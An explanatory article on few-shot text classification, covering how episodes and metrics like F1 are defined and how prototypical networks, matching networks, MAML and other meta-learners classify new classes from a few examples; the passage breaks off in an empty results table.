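# Few-shot text classifiers and human performance: learning new classes from a handful of labelled examples

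## What is few-shot text classification, and how is it scored?

Text classification means assigning a label to a piece of text, such as marking a message as spam or not spam, a review as good or bad, or a paper as epidemiology or embryology. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the usual approach, in which a program learns from a large set of hand-labelled documents how to assign texts to a fixed list of classes. In few-shot text classification, the classifier (the program that assigns the labels) has to sort texts into classes that were not part of its training, using a handful of labelled examples of each new class, usually between one and five.

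Interest in few-shot text classification is mostly practical, since labels are expensive and many classes are rare. *FewRel* (Han, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) found that about 58% of the classes in a widely used collection of labelled news sentences had fewer than 100 examples each. Existing methods did far worse on those classes. People seem to need very few examples. *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning* (Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a child who learns what a giraffe is from one picture in a book.

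### One episode

Han and colleagues built a benchmark, a shared test on which researchers compare their models, and called it FewRel. They illustrate the task with three classes and two example sentences for each. In shortened form:

| Class | What the two example sentences state |
|---|---|
| capital_of | London is the U.K.'s capital; Washington is the U.S.A.'s |
| member_of | Newton was president of the Royal Society; Leibniz belonged to the Prussian Academy of Sciences |
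| birth_name | Mark Twain's real name was Samuel Langhorne Clemens; Maxim Gorky's was Alexei Maximovich Peshkov |

The classifier then has to label one more sentence: "Euler was elected a foreign member of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences." A reader who has no definition of member_of can still tell that this sentence belongs with the ones about Newton and Leibniz.

Researchers call the six labelled sentences the support set and the sentence about Euler the query. This is a 3-way 2-shot task because it has three candidate classes and two examples of each. An N-way K-shot task has N classes with K examples each, so its support set holds N × K texts. One round, with its classes, support set and query, is an episode. Han and colleagues ran 5-way and 10-way episodes with one or five examples per class, and 5-way 1-shot has since become the standard setting for relation classification.

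The Euler episode is an easy one. The word "member" appears in both the query and the Leibniz sentence, so a program that merely counted shared words would get it right. Take the Leibniz sentence away and the classifier has to work out that the president of a learned society is also a member of it. (The word-counting program would still get it right, because "Royal" appears in the Newton sentence too, which is a bad reason for a good answer.)

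FewRel's classes are relations between two entities named in a sentence. In relation classification, the input is a sentence with two entities marked, and the task is to pick the correct relation between them. The answer depends on which two are marked. Sabo, Elazar and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Few-shot Relation Classification*, use a sentence in which the magazine Wired reports that Satya Nadella has taken over at Microsoft. The answer is WorksFor when Nadella and Microsoft are marked, but the sentence expresses no relation between Nadella and Wired.

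Few-shot tests also exist for other kinds of text. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) use six collections in *Boosting Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Text Classification via Label-guided Distance Scaling*, including news stories, Amazon reviews and customers' questions to a bank. The average text length ranges from about 8 words in one collection to about 280 in another. But relation classification is central to the argument about models and people because Han and colleagues also tested human labellers on FewRel episodes.

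### How researchers draw the episodes

A single episode is weak evidence of how well a classifier performs. To build an episode, researchers pick N classes at random, then K examples of each, then a query from the remaining sentences. FewRel's test portion has 20 relations with 700 sentences each. There are 15,504 ways to choose five of the 20 relations, and 700⁵ ways to pick one example of each chosen relation, so the 5-way 1-shot test alone has about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ possible support sets.

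Some of those draws are much easier than others. Five similar relations are harder to tell apart than five unrelated ones, and a single example may not represent its class well. Gao and colleagues point out that if the only example sits at the edge of its class, a query from the middle of that class may lie closer to an example of another class. Researchers therefore average the score over many episodes. *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning* (Snell, Swersky and Zemel, 2017) used 600 to 1,000. Sabo and colleagues used 150,000, in five batches of 30,000, so that they could also report how much the score varied between batches.

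The episode comes from Vinyals and colleagues, who worked mostly on images. They used episodes for both training and testing, on the principle that "test and train conditions must match". In each training round, the model gets a small support set from a few classes, classifies some queries from the same classes, and adjusts its weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) according to its errors. Each round brings different classes, so what the model can carry over is a way of using examples. Snell and colleagues later found that training with more classes than the test uses can work better. On a set of small photographs, training episodes of 20 or 30 classes raised accuracy on 5-way tests. They guessed that the harder training forced the model to draw finer distinctions. They also found that it was usually best to keep the number of shots the same in training and testing.

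Episodes are still the standard format in 2026, although the models have changed a great deal. Large language models can use in-context learning, where the support examples go in the prompt and the model's weights don't change. In *Structured Semantic Information Helps Retrieve Better Examples for In-Context Learning*, Chakma, Surdeanu and Blanco (2026) test such models on 5-way 1-shot episodes by asking five yes-or-no questions, one per relation. If the model answers yes to more than one, they choose at random. *Two-Stage Prompt Optimization for Few-Shot Relation Extraction* (2026) uses the same procedure.

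### Why the test classes have to be new

These tests use different classes for training and testing. Of FewRel's 100 relations, 64 are background classes, used for training with all their labels. Another 16 are for tuning the model's settings, and the last 20 appear only in the test. A more ordinary split would put some sentences of every relation in the training data and the rest in the test. A high score then wouldn't show that the model can learn from one example, because it could ignore the support set and rely on the hundreds of labelled sentences it had already trained on.

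Sabo and colleagues measured how much a model's score depends on having seen the test classes in training. They trained one model design in two ways and tested it on 5-way 5-shot episodes from news text. Its F1 score (explained below) was 61.19 out of 100 when the training data covered the test relations, and 30.04 when the data covered only other relations, as few-shot rules require. So on that test, about half the score depended on familiarity with the classes.

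To generalise to a new relation, a model has to make up for that missing familiarity. A model trained on FewRel's background classes has had 44,800 labelled sentences from which to learn how English expresses relations. It could learn, for example, that the words linking the two names usually matter more than the rest of the sentence, or that a person and a city can be related in several ways. It then has to apply this to a relation for which it has one sentence. Sabo and colleagues often saw almost perfect scores on the training relations and lower scores on new ones, so the skill transfers only in part.

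### Embeddings, pretraining and fine-tuning

Most of the models discussed below turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents the text. Training adjusts the network until texts of the same class get similar embeddings. Texts can then be pictured as points in a space, with similar texts close together. This suits few-shot work because a new class needs no new training. The network embeds the class's one or two examples, and the model checks whether the query's embedding is close to theirs.

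Pretraining is training on large amounts of general text before any work on the task. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, is the base for many few-shot classifiers. It learned largely by filling in hidden words in ordinary prose. Pretraining can use so much text because no one has to label it.

However, a "new" class may already be familiar to a model from pretraining. A model may have had no labelled examples of capital_of and still have processed thousands of sentences about capital cities. Chakma and colleagues excluded one news-based test from their evaluation for this reason. Its relations mostly concern famous people and places, and language models did much better on it than on two comparable tests when the prompt contained only the two names, without the sentence. On such a test, a model may answer correctly from memory, without any help from the example.

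Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on labelled examples of a task. It works well on background classes, which have plenty of labels, but it is risky on the support set because a large network can fit a handful of sentences perfectly by relying on accidental features, a problem called overfitting. Both capital_of sentences in the FewRel example end in initials, "U.K." and "U.S.A.", and nothing in the support set rules out that ending in initials is what defines the class. Vinyals and colleagues reported "massive overfitting" when they fine-tuned an ordinary image classifier on single examples, though its accuracy changed little, rising from 80.0% to 82.3% on handwritten characters and falling from 36.6% to 36.2% on small photographs.

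### Accuracy, precision, recall and F1

Accuracy is the share of queries that the classifier gets right. It needs to be compared with chance accuracy, which is 1/N in an N-way test. That is 20% in 5-way, 10% in 10-way, and one in three for the Euler example. Chance accuracy doesn't depend on the number of shots, because guessing doesn't use the examples. An accuracy of 40% is twice chance in a 5-way test and four times chance in a 10-way test.

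This works well when every query belongs to one of the N classes, as in FewRel's original test. In ordinary text, most pairs of names have none of the five relations being tested, so the correct answer is "none of the above", or NOTA. Sabo and colleagues built a test from news text, Few-Shot TACRED, in which about 97% of queries are NOTA. A program that always answers "none" is about 97% accurate there without finding any relations. Sabo and colleagues therefore call accuracy "meaningless" in these conditions and score with F1 instead.

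F1 combines two other measures, and on this test both leave out the correct "none" answers:

- Precision is the share of the relations the classifier reports that are right.
- Recall is the share of the relations actually present that the classifier finds.

F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Chakma and colleagues report that Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, reached a precision of 31.6% and a recall of 40.3% on Few-Shot TACRED with one example per relation, for an F1 of 35.4. Out of 1,000 queries, about 30 would contain one of the five relations. The model would find 12 of these and miss 18, and it would also report about 26 relations wrongly. If all 26 mistakes fell on queries whose answer was "none", its accuracy would be 95.6%, lower than the roughly 97% of the program that always answers "none". The model still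 has a higher F1, 35.4 against zero, because the program never finds a relation.

The harmonic mean is also lower than the ordinary average when precision and recall differ. A smaller model in the same study, Qwen3-4B, had a precision of 30.8% and a recall of 8.6% when its prompt included paraphrases of the original example. The ordinary average of those figures is 19.7, while the F1 is 13.5.

An F1 of 35 is not equivalent to an accuracy of 35%. In a 5-way test without a "none of the above" (NOTA) option, random guessing gets 20% accuracy. On Few-Shot TACRED, a program that picked one of the five relations at random for every query would have a recall of 20% but a precision of about 0.6%, and so an F1 of roughly 1. Similarly, a fall from 90% accuracy on one test to an F1 of 30 on another reflects both a change in difficulty and a change of metric.

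A human baseline is the score people get on a test under stated conditions, and it applies only to that test. On FewRel in 2018, the best model's accuracy was 23 points below people's on the 5-way 1-shot test and 29 points below on the 10-way 1-shot test. The gap may be different for newer classifiers and on other tests.

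## How do metric-based models classify from one to five examples?

A metric-based model embeds the query and the support set with the same network, called the encoder, and picks the class nearest to the query according to a metric, which is a rule for measuring distance. The encoder learns from episodes drawn from background classes, and its weights stay fixed when a new class arrives.

Metric-based models were among those that performed worse than people on FewRel in 2018. They are simple enough to work through by hand, which helps show where the errors come from when there is only one example.

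### Nearest neighbour and matching networks

The simplest rule, nearest neighbour, gives the query the label of the closest support example. Its accuracy depends heavily on the embedding. In 5-way 1-shot tests on handwritten characters by Vinyals and colleagues, nearest neighbour got 41.7% when it compared raw pixels and 80.0% when it compared embeddings from an ordinary image classifier. Their matching network, which trains its embedding for this task, got 98.1%.

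A matching network lets every support example vote. The closer an example lies to the query, the more its vote counts:

weight of example i = exp(cos(query, example i)) / sum of exp(cos(query, example j)) over all support examples j

Here cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1 (this operation is called a softmax), and the probability of a class is the total weight of its examples. Because cosine similarity is always between −1 and 1, even a perfect match in a 5-way 1-shot episode can't get a probability above 65%. Later implementations multiply the cosine by a constant to raise this limit.

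Vinyals and colleagues also tried letting the embedding of each example depend on the rest of the support set, so that the model could place two very similar examples further apart. This raised accuracy by about two points on small photographs but did not improve it on handwritten characters.

"Matching Networks for One Shot Learning" reports one test on text. Each labelled example was a sentence with a word missing, and the label was the missing word. The model had to choose which of five such words filled the gap in a new sentence. Its accuracy was 32.4% with one example per word, 36.1% with two and 38.2% with three, where chance was 20%. A language model trained on all the words got 72.8%. The matching model's encoder was very simple, which probably explains much of the difference.

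### Prototypical networks

Snell and colleagues replaced the vote with an average. For each class, a prototypical network averages the embeddings of the K support examples, z₁ to z_K, and uses the result as the class's prototype:

c = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K) / K

It then measures the squared Euclidean distance d from the query to each prototype, which means squaring the difference along every dimension and adding up the squares. A softmax over the negative distances gives the probabilities:

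p(class A) = exp(−d to A's prototype) / sum of exp(−d) over all classes

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose there is a query at (1, 1) whose true class is A. With one example each, class A has (4, 0) and class B has (1, 3). The second examples are (0, 0) for A and (1, 5) for B.

| | A's prototype | B's prototype | Distance to A | Distance to B | p(A) |
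|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One example each | (4, 0) | (1, 3) | 10 | 4 | 0.002 |
| Two examples each | (2, 0) | (1, 4) | 2 | 9 | 0.999 |

With one example, the model gives the wrong class a probability close to 1. That example, at (4, 0), happens to lie far to one side of the query, and adding the example at (0, 0) moves the average back toward the query. A second example can also make the prediction worse if it is the unrepresentative one.

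Training uses the same calculation. The loss, which training tries to minimize, is −log of the probability the model gave the correct class. It is 6.0 for the one-example episode above and 0.001 for the two-example episode. After each episode, training adjusts the encoder to lower the average loss over the queries, which it can do by moving queries towards their own class's prototype or away from the others. Prototypes have no weights, so everything the model learns is in the encoder.

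The probabilities depend only on differences between distances. A query at squared distances of 100 and 104 from the two prototypes gets 98% for the nearer class, the same as a query at squared distances of 0 and 4. The model can therefore assign a class high probability even when the query is far from every prototype, which matters a great deal on tests with a "none of the above" option.

### Why the result is a linear classifier

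A linear classifier scores each class by multiplying the inputs by fixed weights and adding a constant, so the boundary between two classes is a straight line (or a flat surface, in more dimensions). Prototypical networks turn out to do exactly this. For a query z and a prototype c, the negative squared distance expands to

−‖z − c‖² = −z·z + 2c·z − c·c

The term z·z is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The remaining terms give each class a weight vector, 2c, and a constant, −c·c. In the two-example episode, A's score at a point (x, y) is 4x − 4 and B's is 2x + 8y − 17. At the query, the scores are 0 and −7. They differ by 7, as do the squared distances, 2 and 9.

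Many real categories don't have straight edges, but Snell and colleagues argue that the encoder can learn an embedding in which straight boundaries are good enough. It can do this because it is a deep network with plenty of background data to learn from. The part of the model that has to work from five or fewer examples then has very little freedom to overfit.

Snell and colleagues found that squared Euclidean distance worked much better than cosine similarity for classifying photographs, both in their own model and in matching networks. They suggest that averaging suits Euclidean distance because the average of a set of points is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them, and cosine similarity has no equivalent property. Cosine similarity also ignores how far apart points are. In the two-example episode, the query's cosine similarity is 0.71 to A's prototype and 0.86 to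 B's, so cosine would pick B even though A is much nearer.

A prototypical network averages the examples in each class, so with one example per class it is the same model as a matching network that uses the same distance. Yet in 5-way 1-shot tests on small photographs, Snell and colleagues' prototypical network reached 49.42% accuracy and the matching network 43.40%. Averaging can't explain this gap, which probably comes from the prototypical network's Euclidean distance and larger training episodes. With five examples per class, the gap was wider, at 68.20% against 51.09%.

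### Why five examples beat one

The gain from extra examples follows from a short piece of statistics. Suppose the embeddings of class A scatter around a true centre μ, and call the average squared distance from that centre σ², the within-class variance. The prototype's error is the average of the errors of its examples:

c − μ = [(z₁ − μ) + (z₂ − μ) + … + (z_K − μ)] / K

Now square this and take the expected value. The products of two different examples' errors average to zero, because the draws are independent and each error has a mean of zero. That leaves K terms of size σ², over K²:

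expected ‖c − μ‖² = σ² / K

A prototype built from one example is as far from the centre of its class as a typical text in that class. Averaging five examples instead of one removes 80% of the expected squared error, and adding five more removes only another 10% of the original error.

The query is also off-centre, so its expected squared distance from its own prototype is σ² + σ²/K. If class B has the same variance, and S is the squared distance between the two true centres, the query's expected squared distance from B's prototype is S + σ² + σ²/K. The difference is S for any K, so even with a single example per class, the query is closer to the correct prototype on average. But the distances vary around their averages, and in any one episode this variation can be large enough to reverse the answer, as it did with the example at (4, 0).

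Cao, Law and Fidler (2019), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning*, turned this into a guarantee. They assumed that the embeddings of every class form bell-shaped clouds of the same shape. For two classes, let α be the query's distance to the wrong prototype minus its distance to the right one, so that the model is correct whenever α is above zero. A standard inequality then gives

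accuracy ≥ (mean of α)² / [(mean of α)² + variance of α]

The mean depends on how far apart the classes are. In the variance, the within-class spread is always multiplied by 1 + 1/K, where K is the number of labelled examples per class. That factor is 2 with one example, 1.2 with five and 1.1 with ten. It can't go below 1, because the query still varies however good the prototype is. Accuracy levelled off in a similar way in their tests on small photographs. A network trained on 1-shot episodes was 48.9% accurate with one labelled example per class at test time, 64.7% with five and 68.9% with ten.

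The analysis also suggests why training should use the same number of examples per class as the test. Spread within a class reduces accuracy most when there is only one example, so 1-shot training mainly shrinks that spread. With ten examples, averaging already offsets much of it, and training can concentrate on pushing the classes apart. A network trained on 10-shot episodes beat the 1-shot network on 10-shot tests, with 72.5% accuracy, but it reached only 40.0% on 1-shot tests, about nine points below the 1-shot network.

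This is awkward in practice because nobody knows in advance how many examples a user will have. Cao and colleagues address this by processing the embeddings after training, keeping the 60 directions in which class centres vary most and individual examples vary least. This raised the 1-shot accuracy of a network trained on 5-shot episodes from 44.8% to 50.2%, slightly above that of the network trained for the 1-shot test.

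### The geometry of few-shot errors

A prototype classifier's error depends on the shape of the scatter as well as on class separation, spread and K. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022) analysed this error in more detail in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*. They took an image network trained on 1,000 categories and tested it on 1,000 new ones, two at a time. Accuracy was 92.0% with prototypes from one photograph per category and 98.6% with prototypes from five, where chance is 50%. Before any training, the same network reached 56% with five photographs, below the 66% from comparing raw pixels.

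For a query from class A against a rival class B, their formula gives a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ½ × [S + (R_B²/R_A² − 1)/K] / √[1/(D × K) + O_B/K + O_A]

The expected error is the share of a bell curve that lies more than SNR standard deviations above the mean, so a ratio of 1 means 16% errors and a ratio of 2 about 2%. The symbols are:

- S is the squared distance between the two class centres, relative to A's spread.
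- R_A and R_B are the radii of the two classes, meaning how far their examples spread from the centre.
- D is the effective number of directions in which A's examples vary.
- O_A and O_B are overlaps: how much of each class's variation runs along the line between the two centres.

Sorscher and colleagues measured a D of about 35 in their network. With that value and, for illustration, S = 0.5, equal radii and overlaps of 0.01, the formula gives 13% errors with one example, 3% with five and 0.6% with an unlimited number.

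Errors never reach zero because O_A is not divided by K. O_A comes from the query's own variation along the line between the classes, which more examples can't remove. Suppose the two classes are membership of a learned society and leadership of one. Sentences about members range from "belongs to" to "presides over", so the membership class varies in exactly the direction that separates it from the leadership class. A better prototype won't help much with a sentence about the society's president. Kishida re-derived the formula in a student paper, *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, and found that errors in simulations kept falling somewhat below the predicted minimum, so that minimum is approximate.

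The term with the radii explains why errors between two classes can be lopsided. A class with widely varying examples gets a noisier prototype, which tends to lie further from every query, including queries from that class. When choosing between prairie gentian and plumbago, two flowering plants, with one example of each, the network recognised 87% of the prairie gentians but only 44% of the plumbagos, which is below chance. The effect fades as K grows.

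More surprisingly, the formula predicts higher accuracy for classes that vary in many directions. An example's accidental features are then unlikely to align with those of the query, and the noise mostly cancels. I don't think this conflicts with the result from Cao and colleagues, although they seem to argue the opposite, since they expect the best embedding for 1-shot tests to have fewer dimensions.

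Cao and colleagues measured the dimensions of the embedding space across all classes, while Sorscher and colleagues counted the directions of variation within a single class.

Whether averaging the examples into a prototype beats nearest neighbour also depends on the number of dimensions, D. Sorscher and colleagues found that nearest neighbour overtakes prototypes only when there are more than roughly e^(D/10) examples per class. For D = 35 that is about 33 examples, far more than any few-shot test provides. Methods that fit a boundary to the individual examples were no better than prototypes until there were about eight examples per class.

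A prototype can also be made from a category's name, without any examples. Sorscher and colleagues mapped word embeddings of the category names into the image network's space and used the results as prototypes. Accuracy was 93.4%, slightly better than with one photograph per category. The name-based prototypes lay further from the true class centres than the single-photograph ones did, but the photographs varied less along the line between two name-based prototypes.

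The formula also predicted errors when Sorscher and colleagues replaced the network with recordings from 168 neurons in macaque visual cortex. Using human brain scans, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) found in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* that the distance between class centres explained which brain areas classified well, while the number of dimensions explained classification in most layers of artificial networks. All of these tests used images. The algebra applies to any embedding, but these tests don't show how large the overlaps and radii are for sentences.

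### Attention, routing and what replaced them

Plain averaging may be too crude for text because people can express the same relation or request in very different words. Geng, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Induction Networks for Few-Shot Text Classification*, argued that averaging mixes what the examples share with what is peculiar to each sentence. Several groups responded by weighting the average. Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Attention-Based Prototypical Networks for Noisy Few-Shot Relation Classification*, gave more weight to the most useful support examples and embedding dimensions. Sun, Zhou and Lv (2019), in *Hierarchical Attention Prototypical Networks for Few-Shot Text Classification*, added weights for individual words. Weighting the examples can't help in a 1-shot test because a single example always gets all the weight.

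Geng and colleagues' induction network weights the examples by dynamic routing. It passes each example's embedding through a shared transformation, then sums the results with equal weights to form a class vector. Over three rounds, it raises the weights of examples that match the class vector, lowers the others and recomputes the sum, so an example unlike the rest contributes little. A small network trained with the encoder, rather than a fixed distance, scores how well the query matches the class vector.

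On a test of Amazon reviews with five examples per class, the induction network reached 85.6% accuracy, compared with 68.2% for a prototypical network. Only a little of this gain came from the routing, since accuracy was still 83.1% when Geng and colleagues replaced it with a plain sum and kept the learned scoring.

Two years later, Dopierre, Gravier and Logerais (2021), in *A Neural Few-Shot Text Classification Reality Check*, pointed out that such comparisons often gave each method a different encoder. They reran the methods, all with BERT as the encoder. They also added tests of intent detection, where the model must identify what a user of a chatbot or voice assistant wants. The last column below comes from one of these, a 5-way 5-shot test.

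| Method | Amazon reviews, original encoders | Amazon reviews, BERT | Intent detection, BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching network (cosine) | 65.7 | 81.9 | 81.0 |
| Prototypical network (Euclidean) | 68.2 | 80.0 | 91.8 |
| Relation network (learned scoring) | 83.1 | 81.7 | 69.0 |
| Induction network | 85.6 | 79.3 | 40.6 |
| Ordinary classifier on BERT | – | 80.7 | 79.8 |

The induction network's 17-point lead on the reviews disappeared. On intent detection it performed very poorly, even on its training classes, which suggests that its training failed with this encoder and that 40.6% is a poor measure of the method. The prototypical network, which has no weights beyond the encoder, was the best of the five. Dopierre and colleagues argue that BERT already arranges texts well enough for a fixed distance to work, so additional components have little left to learn.

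They also confirmed how much the choice of distance matters. Switching the matching network from cosine to Euclidean distance raised its intent detection score from 81.0% to 89.1%, above the 85.6% of a prototypical network with cosine. Scores also depended on which examples were in the support set. The standard version of the Amazon test always uses the same five examples per class, and drawing new ones moved most scores by one to three points, about as much as many published improvements.

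*Dynamic Memory Induction Networks for Few-Shot Text Classification* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2020) reported gains of two to four points on two text collections. For each new task, *TART* (2023) adapts the space in which the model measures distance. Its accuracy across several collections averaged 69.0% with one example and 82.3% with five. It led the previous best method by 5.1 points with one example but only 0.9 with five, as one would expect if extra examples provide much of the same benefit. By 2025 some comparisons had moved to other kinds of model. *Active Few-Shot Learning for Text Classification* (2025), for instance, tests the pretrained language models BART and FLAN-T5 alongside Gemma 2, which gets its examples in the prompt.

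## How do meta-learning models learn to adapt to new classes?

In a prototypical network, the examples of a new class change only the prototypes, not the weights. In other models, the examples change more, and some of these models adjust their weights for each new task. Researchers call the general approach meta-learning, or "learning to learn". Metric-based models that train in episodes are a simple case of it.

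A meta-learning model trains on many small tasks and then has to handle a new task, much as an ordinary classifier trains on many texts and then has to label a new text. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) describes this as treating whole tasks as training examples. In few-shot classification, each task is called an episode.

### MAML: learning where to start

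Fine-tuning a large network on a handful of sentences usually leads to overfitting. Finn and colleagues proposed choosing the network's starting weights so that a step or two of fine-tuning works well anyway. Their algorithm, MAML, has two nested updates:

- **Inner update.** Starting from shared weights θ, the model takes one gradient step on the support set of task i. This gives adapted weights θ′ᵢ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ), where Lᵢ is the loss on the task, ∇ is its gradient (the slope of the loss) and α is the step size.
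- **Outer update.** The adapted model classifies the task's queries. MAML adds up the query losses over several tasks and moves the starting weights to reduce the total: θ ← θ − β∇ΣLᵢ(θ′ᵢ), with its own step size β.

The model then throws the adapted weights away and draws new tasks. At test time only the inner update remains.

Suppose a model has a single weight θ, which starts at 0, and task A has the loss (θ − 3)² on both its support set and its queries. The slope of the loss at 0 is 2 × (0 − 3) = −6, so with an inner learning rate α of 0.25, the inner update moves the weight to 0 + 0.25 × 6 = 1.5. The loss falls from 9 to 2.25.

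The outer update depends on how the loss at the adapted weight, 1.5, changes as the starting weight θ moves. The adapted weight is θ′ = θ − 0.5(θ − 3) = 0.5θ + 1.5, so it moves half as far as θ does. The slope of the loss at 1.5 is −3, so the outer gradient is half of that, −1.5. Because this gradient is negative, MAML raises θ, from 0 to 0.15 if the outer learning rate β is 0.1.

With task A alone, MAML ends up at θ = 3, the minimum of that task's loss. Adding task B, which has the steeper loss 2(θ + 1)² and its minimum at −1, doesn't change this, because an inner step of size 0.25 lands exactly on −1 from any starting point. From 3, one inner step therefore brings the loss on both tasks to zero. Ordinary training on the two tasks together minimises the loss before any adaptation and settles at θ = 1/3. From there, one step solves task B but leaves a loss of 1.78 on task A. MAML's starting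 point is good only for adapting from, since its loss on task B is 32 before the inner step.

Finn and colleagues showed the same effect by having networks fit new sine curves of random height and phase from a few points. A network pretrained on all the curves at once failed because different curves give different outputs for the same input. A network trained with MAML could fit a curve from points in one half of the range and continue it correctly into the other half, so it had learned that the curves repeat.

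On mini-ImageNet, the standard few-shot collection of small photographs, MAML reached 48.7% accuracy in 5-way 1-shot tests, compared with 43.6% for matching networks and 28.9% for a fine-tuned ordinary network. In a real network, the factor of one half from the worked example becomes a large matrix of second derivatives, which takes a lot of computation to use. Finn and colleagues tried leaving it out, which would change the outer gradient in the example from −1.5 to −3. Accuracy fell only slightly, to 48.1%, and the computation ran about a third faster.

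### Three meta-learners tested on FewRel

In their FewRel comparison, Han and colleagues tested three meta-learners (Meta Networks, SNAIL and a graph neural network) but not MAML. All three came from work on images.

**Meta Networks.** MAML changes the weights by a gradient step, but Munkhdalai and Yu (2017), in *Meta Networks*, trained a second network to produce the changes. Their model has slow weights, which ordinary training adjusts over many episodes, and fast weights, which the second network generates afresh for each task. In outline, it works like this:

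1. The classifier processes each support example and computes the gradient of its loss, which indicates how the slow weights would have to change to get that example right.
2. The second network converts each gradient into a set of fast weights. The model stores these in a memory, filed under the example's embedding.
3. When a query arrives, the model compares its embedding with the stored ones and mixes the fast weights accordingly, giving more weight to those of similar examples.
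4. The classifier processes the query with its slow weights and the mixed fast weights in parallel and adds the results.

This model retrieves pieces of a classifier from similar examples, whereas a matching network retrieves their labels. For the sentence about Euler, it would assemble fast weights mostly from the Newton and Leibniz sentences, if the embeddings place those nearby.

The embedding network also has fast weights, one set per task. Without them, accuracy on 20-way 1-shot tests of handwritten characters fell from 97.0% to 96.1%. When the classifier had fast weights but no slow weights, training failed, and the best such model did no better than one that gives every input the same label.

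**SNAIL.** Mishra, Rohaninejad and colleagues (2017), in *A Simple Neural Attentive Meta-Learner*, objected that the designers of other methods had built in a strategy, such as taking gradient steps or comparing distances. They preferred a general network that could learn its own strategy. SNAIL takes the support set as a sequence of example–label pairs in random order, followed by the unlabelled query, and predicts the query's label. A 5-way 5-shot episode is a sequence of 26 items.

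The model alternates two kinds of layer. Temporal convolutions combine each item with earlier ones at fixed distances that double from layer to layer, so a few layers cover the whole sequence. Attention layers let the model pick out particular earlier items by their content, however far back they are. Mishra and colleagues trained a single model on episodes with one to five examples per class, whereas earlier work had trained a separate model for each number of examples. It reached 55.7% accuracy on 5-way 1-shot mini-ImageNet.

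SNAIL adapts to a new task through the way its layers combine the items in the sequence, without changing any weights. This is similar to in-context learning in large language models, which also use attention over earlier text, but SNAIL was trained only on episodes.

*Few-Shot Learning with Graph Neural Networks* (Garcia and Bruna, 2017) represents the episode as a graph, a set of nodes joined by weighted connections. The support examples and the query are the nodes, and every node connects to every other. Each node contains the embedding of its text or image and one slot per class. For a labelled example, the slot for its class is 1 and the others are 0. The query's slots all start at 1/N, where N is the number of classes, because its label is unknown.

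A small network then computes the strength of the connection between two nodes from the differences between them. Each node takes in a weighted mix of the others, and the process repeats with new connection strengths. Suppose the Euler query connects to the two member_of sentences with strength 0.3 each and to the other four sentences with strength 0.1 each. Ignoring the transformation that each layer also applies, the query's slots change from one third each to 0.6 for member_of and 0.2 for each of the others.

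Garcia and Bruna show that prototypical networks are a special case of their graph model. If each example connects only to those of its own class, with equal strength, the first round of mixing produces the class averages. The graph model can also learn other patterns of connection and include unlabelled texts as extra nodes. It has to learn these patterns from the background classes, because the connection strengths depend on trained weights.

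### Weighting words by how informative they are

These methods carried over less well to text. Photographs share low-level features such as edges, so what a network learns from one class of object is useful for the next. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Few-shot Text Classification with Distributional Signatures*, argue that a word that identifies one class may be useless for another. One of their datasets sorts HuffPost headlines into sections, including "fifty", for middle-aged readers. "Grandma" is a strong clue to that section, but a prototypical network that had never trained on "fifty" focused on words like "date" instead.

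"Few-shot Text Classification with Distributional Signatures" describes a model in which the part that weights words by importance receives only two statistics for each word, not the word itself. One is general importance, s = ε / (ε + P), where P is the word's share of all words in the training texts and ε is 0.001. A word that makes up 5% of the text, as "the" roughly does, scores 0.02, and a word that occurs once in 100,000 scores 0.99.

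The other statistic, t, measures a word's importance for the task at hand. A simple classifier fitted to the support set estimates how likely each class is given the word, and t is 1 divided by the entropy of those probabilities (a measure of how evenly they are spread). In a 5-way episode, t is 0.62 for a word that makes all five classes equally likely, and 2.16 for a word that gives one class a 90% probability and splits the rest equally among the other four.

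A small network converts the two numbers for every word in the text into weights, which the model uses to average the word embeddings. The model then fits a linear classifier to the support set by ridge regression, a standard method that penalises large coefficients. Ridge regression has an exact solution, so training can trace errors on the queries back through it to the word weights. Training updates the network across episodes but fits the regression afresh in each one.

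The weight the model gives a word depends on which classes are in the episode. In a Reuters article about Finnish unemployment, it gave "statistical" little weight when the other classes were economic ones such as retail and production indices, and more weight when they were cocoa, aluminium and copper.

Across six text collections, the model averaged 60.1% accuracy in 5-way 1-shot tests. A prototypical network with an ordinary convolutional encoder averaged 40.1%, below the 43.3% of a nearest-neighbour rule on plain averages of word embeddings. When Bao and colleagues also gave the weighting network the word embeddings, so that it could identify individual words, the model's accuracy fell to 54.8%. This fits their explanation of why knowledge about particular words transfers badly.

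On relation classification, tested with only the 80 published FewRel relations, their model scored 67.1% and the prototypical network 49.7%. BERT embeddings raised their model's score to 70.1% but did not improve its score on headlines. They suggest that a headline's section depends mostly on keywords, while the relation between two names depends on the whole sentence.

### Does training in episodes help?

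All of these methods train in episodes, and Snell and colleagues credited episodes with part of their success. A simple alternative is to train an ordinary classifier on all the background classes, keep its encoder, and fit a new top layer to the support set. Early comparisons made this approach look very weak, as with the 28.9% accuracy that Finn and colleagues quoted.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A Closer Look at Few-shot Classification*, found that earlier work had underestimated the baseline. Standard image-training techniques, such as random crops and colour changes, raised the accuracy of their version from 54.5% to 62.5% in 5-way 5-shot tests. They also tried a variant that classifies by cosine similarity. The table gives accuracy in 5-way tests. The last column comes from a harder test, in which models trained on the general photographs of mini-ImageNet had to distinguish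 bird species.

| Method | mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | Birds, 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
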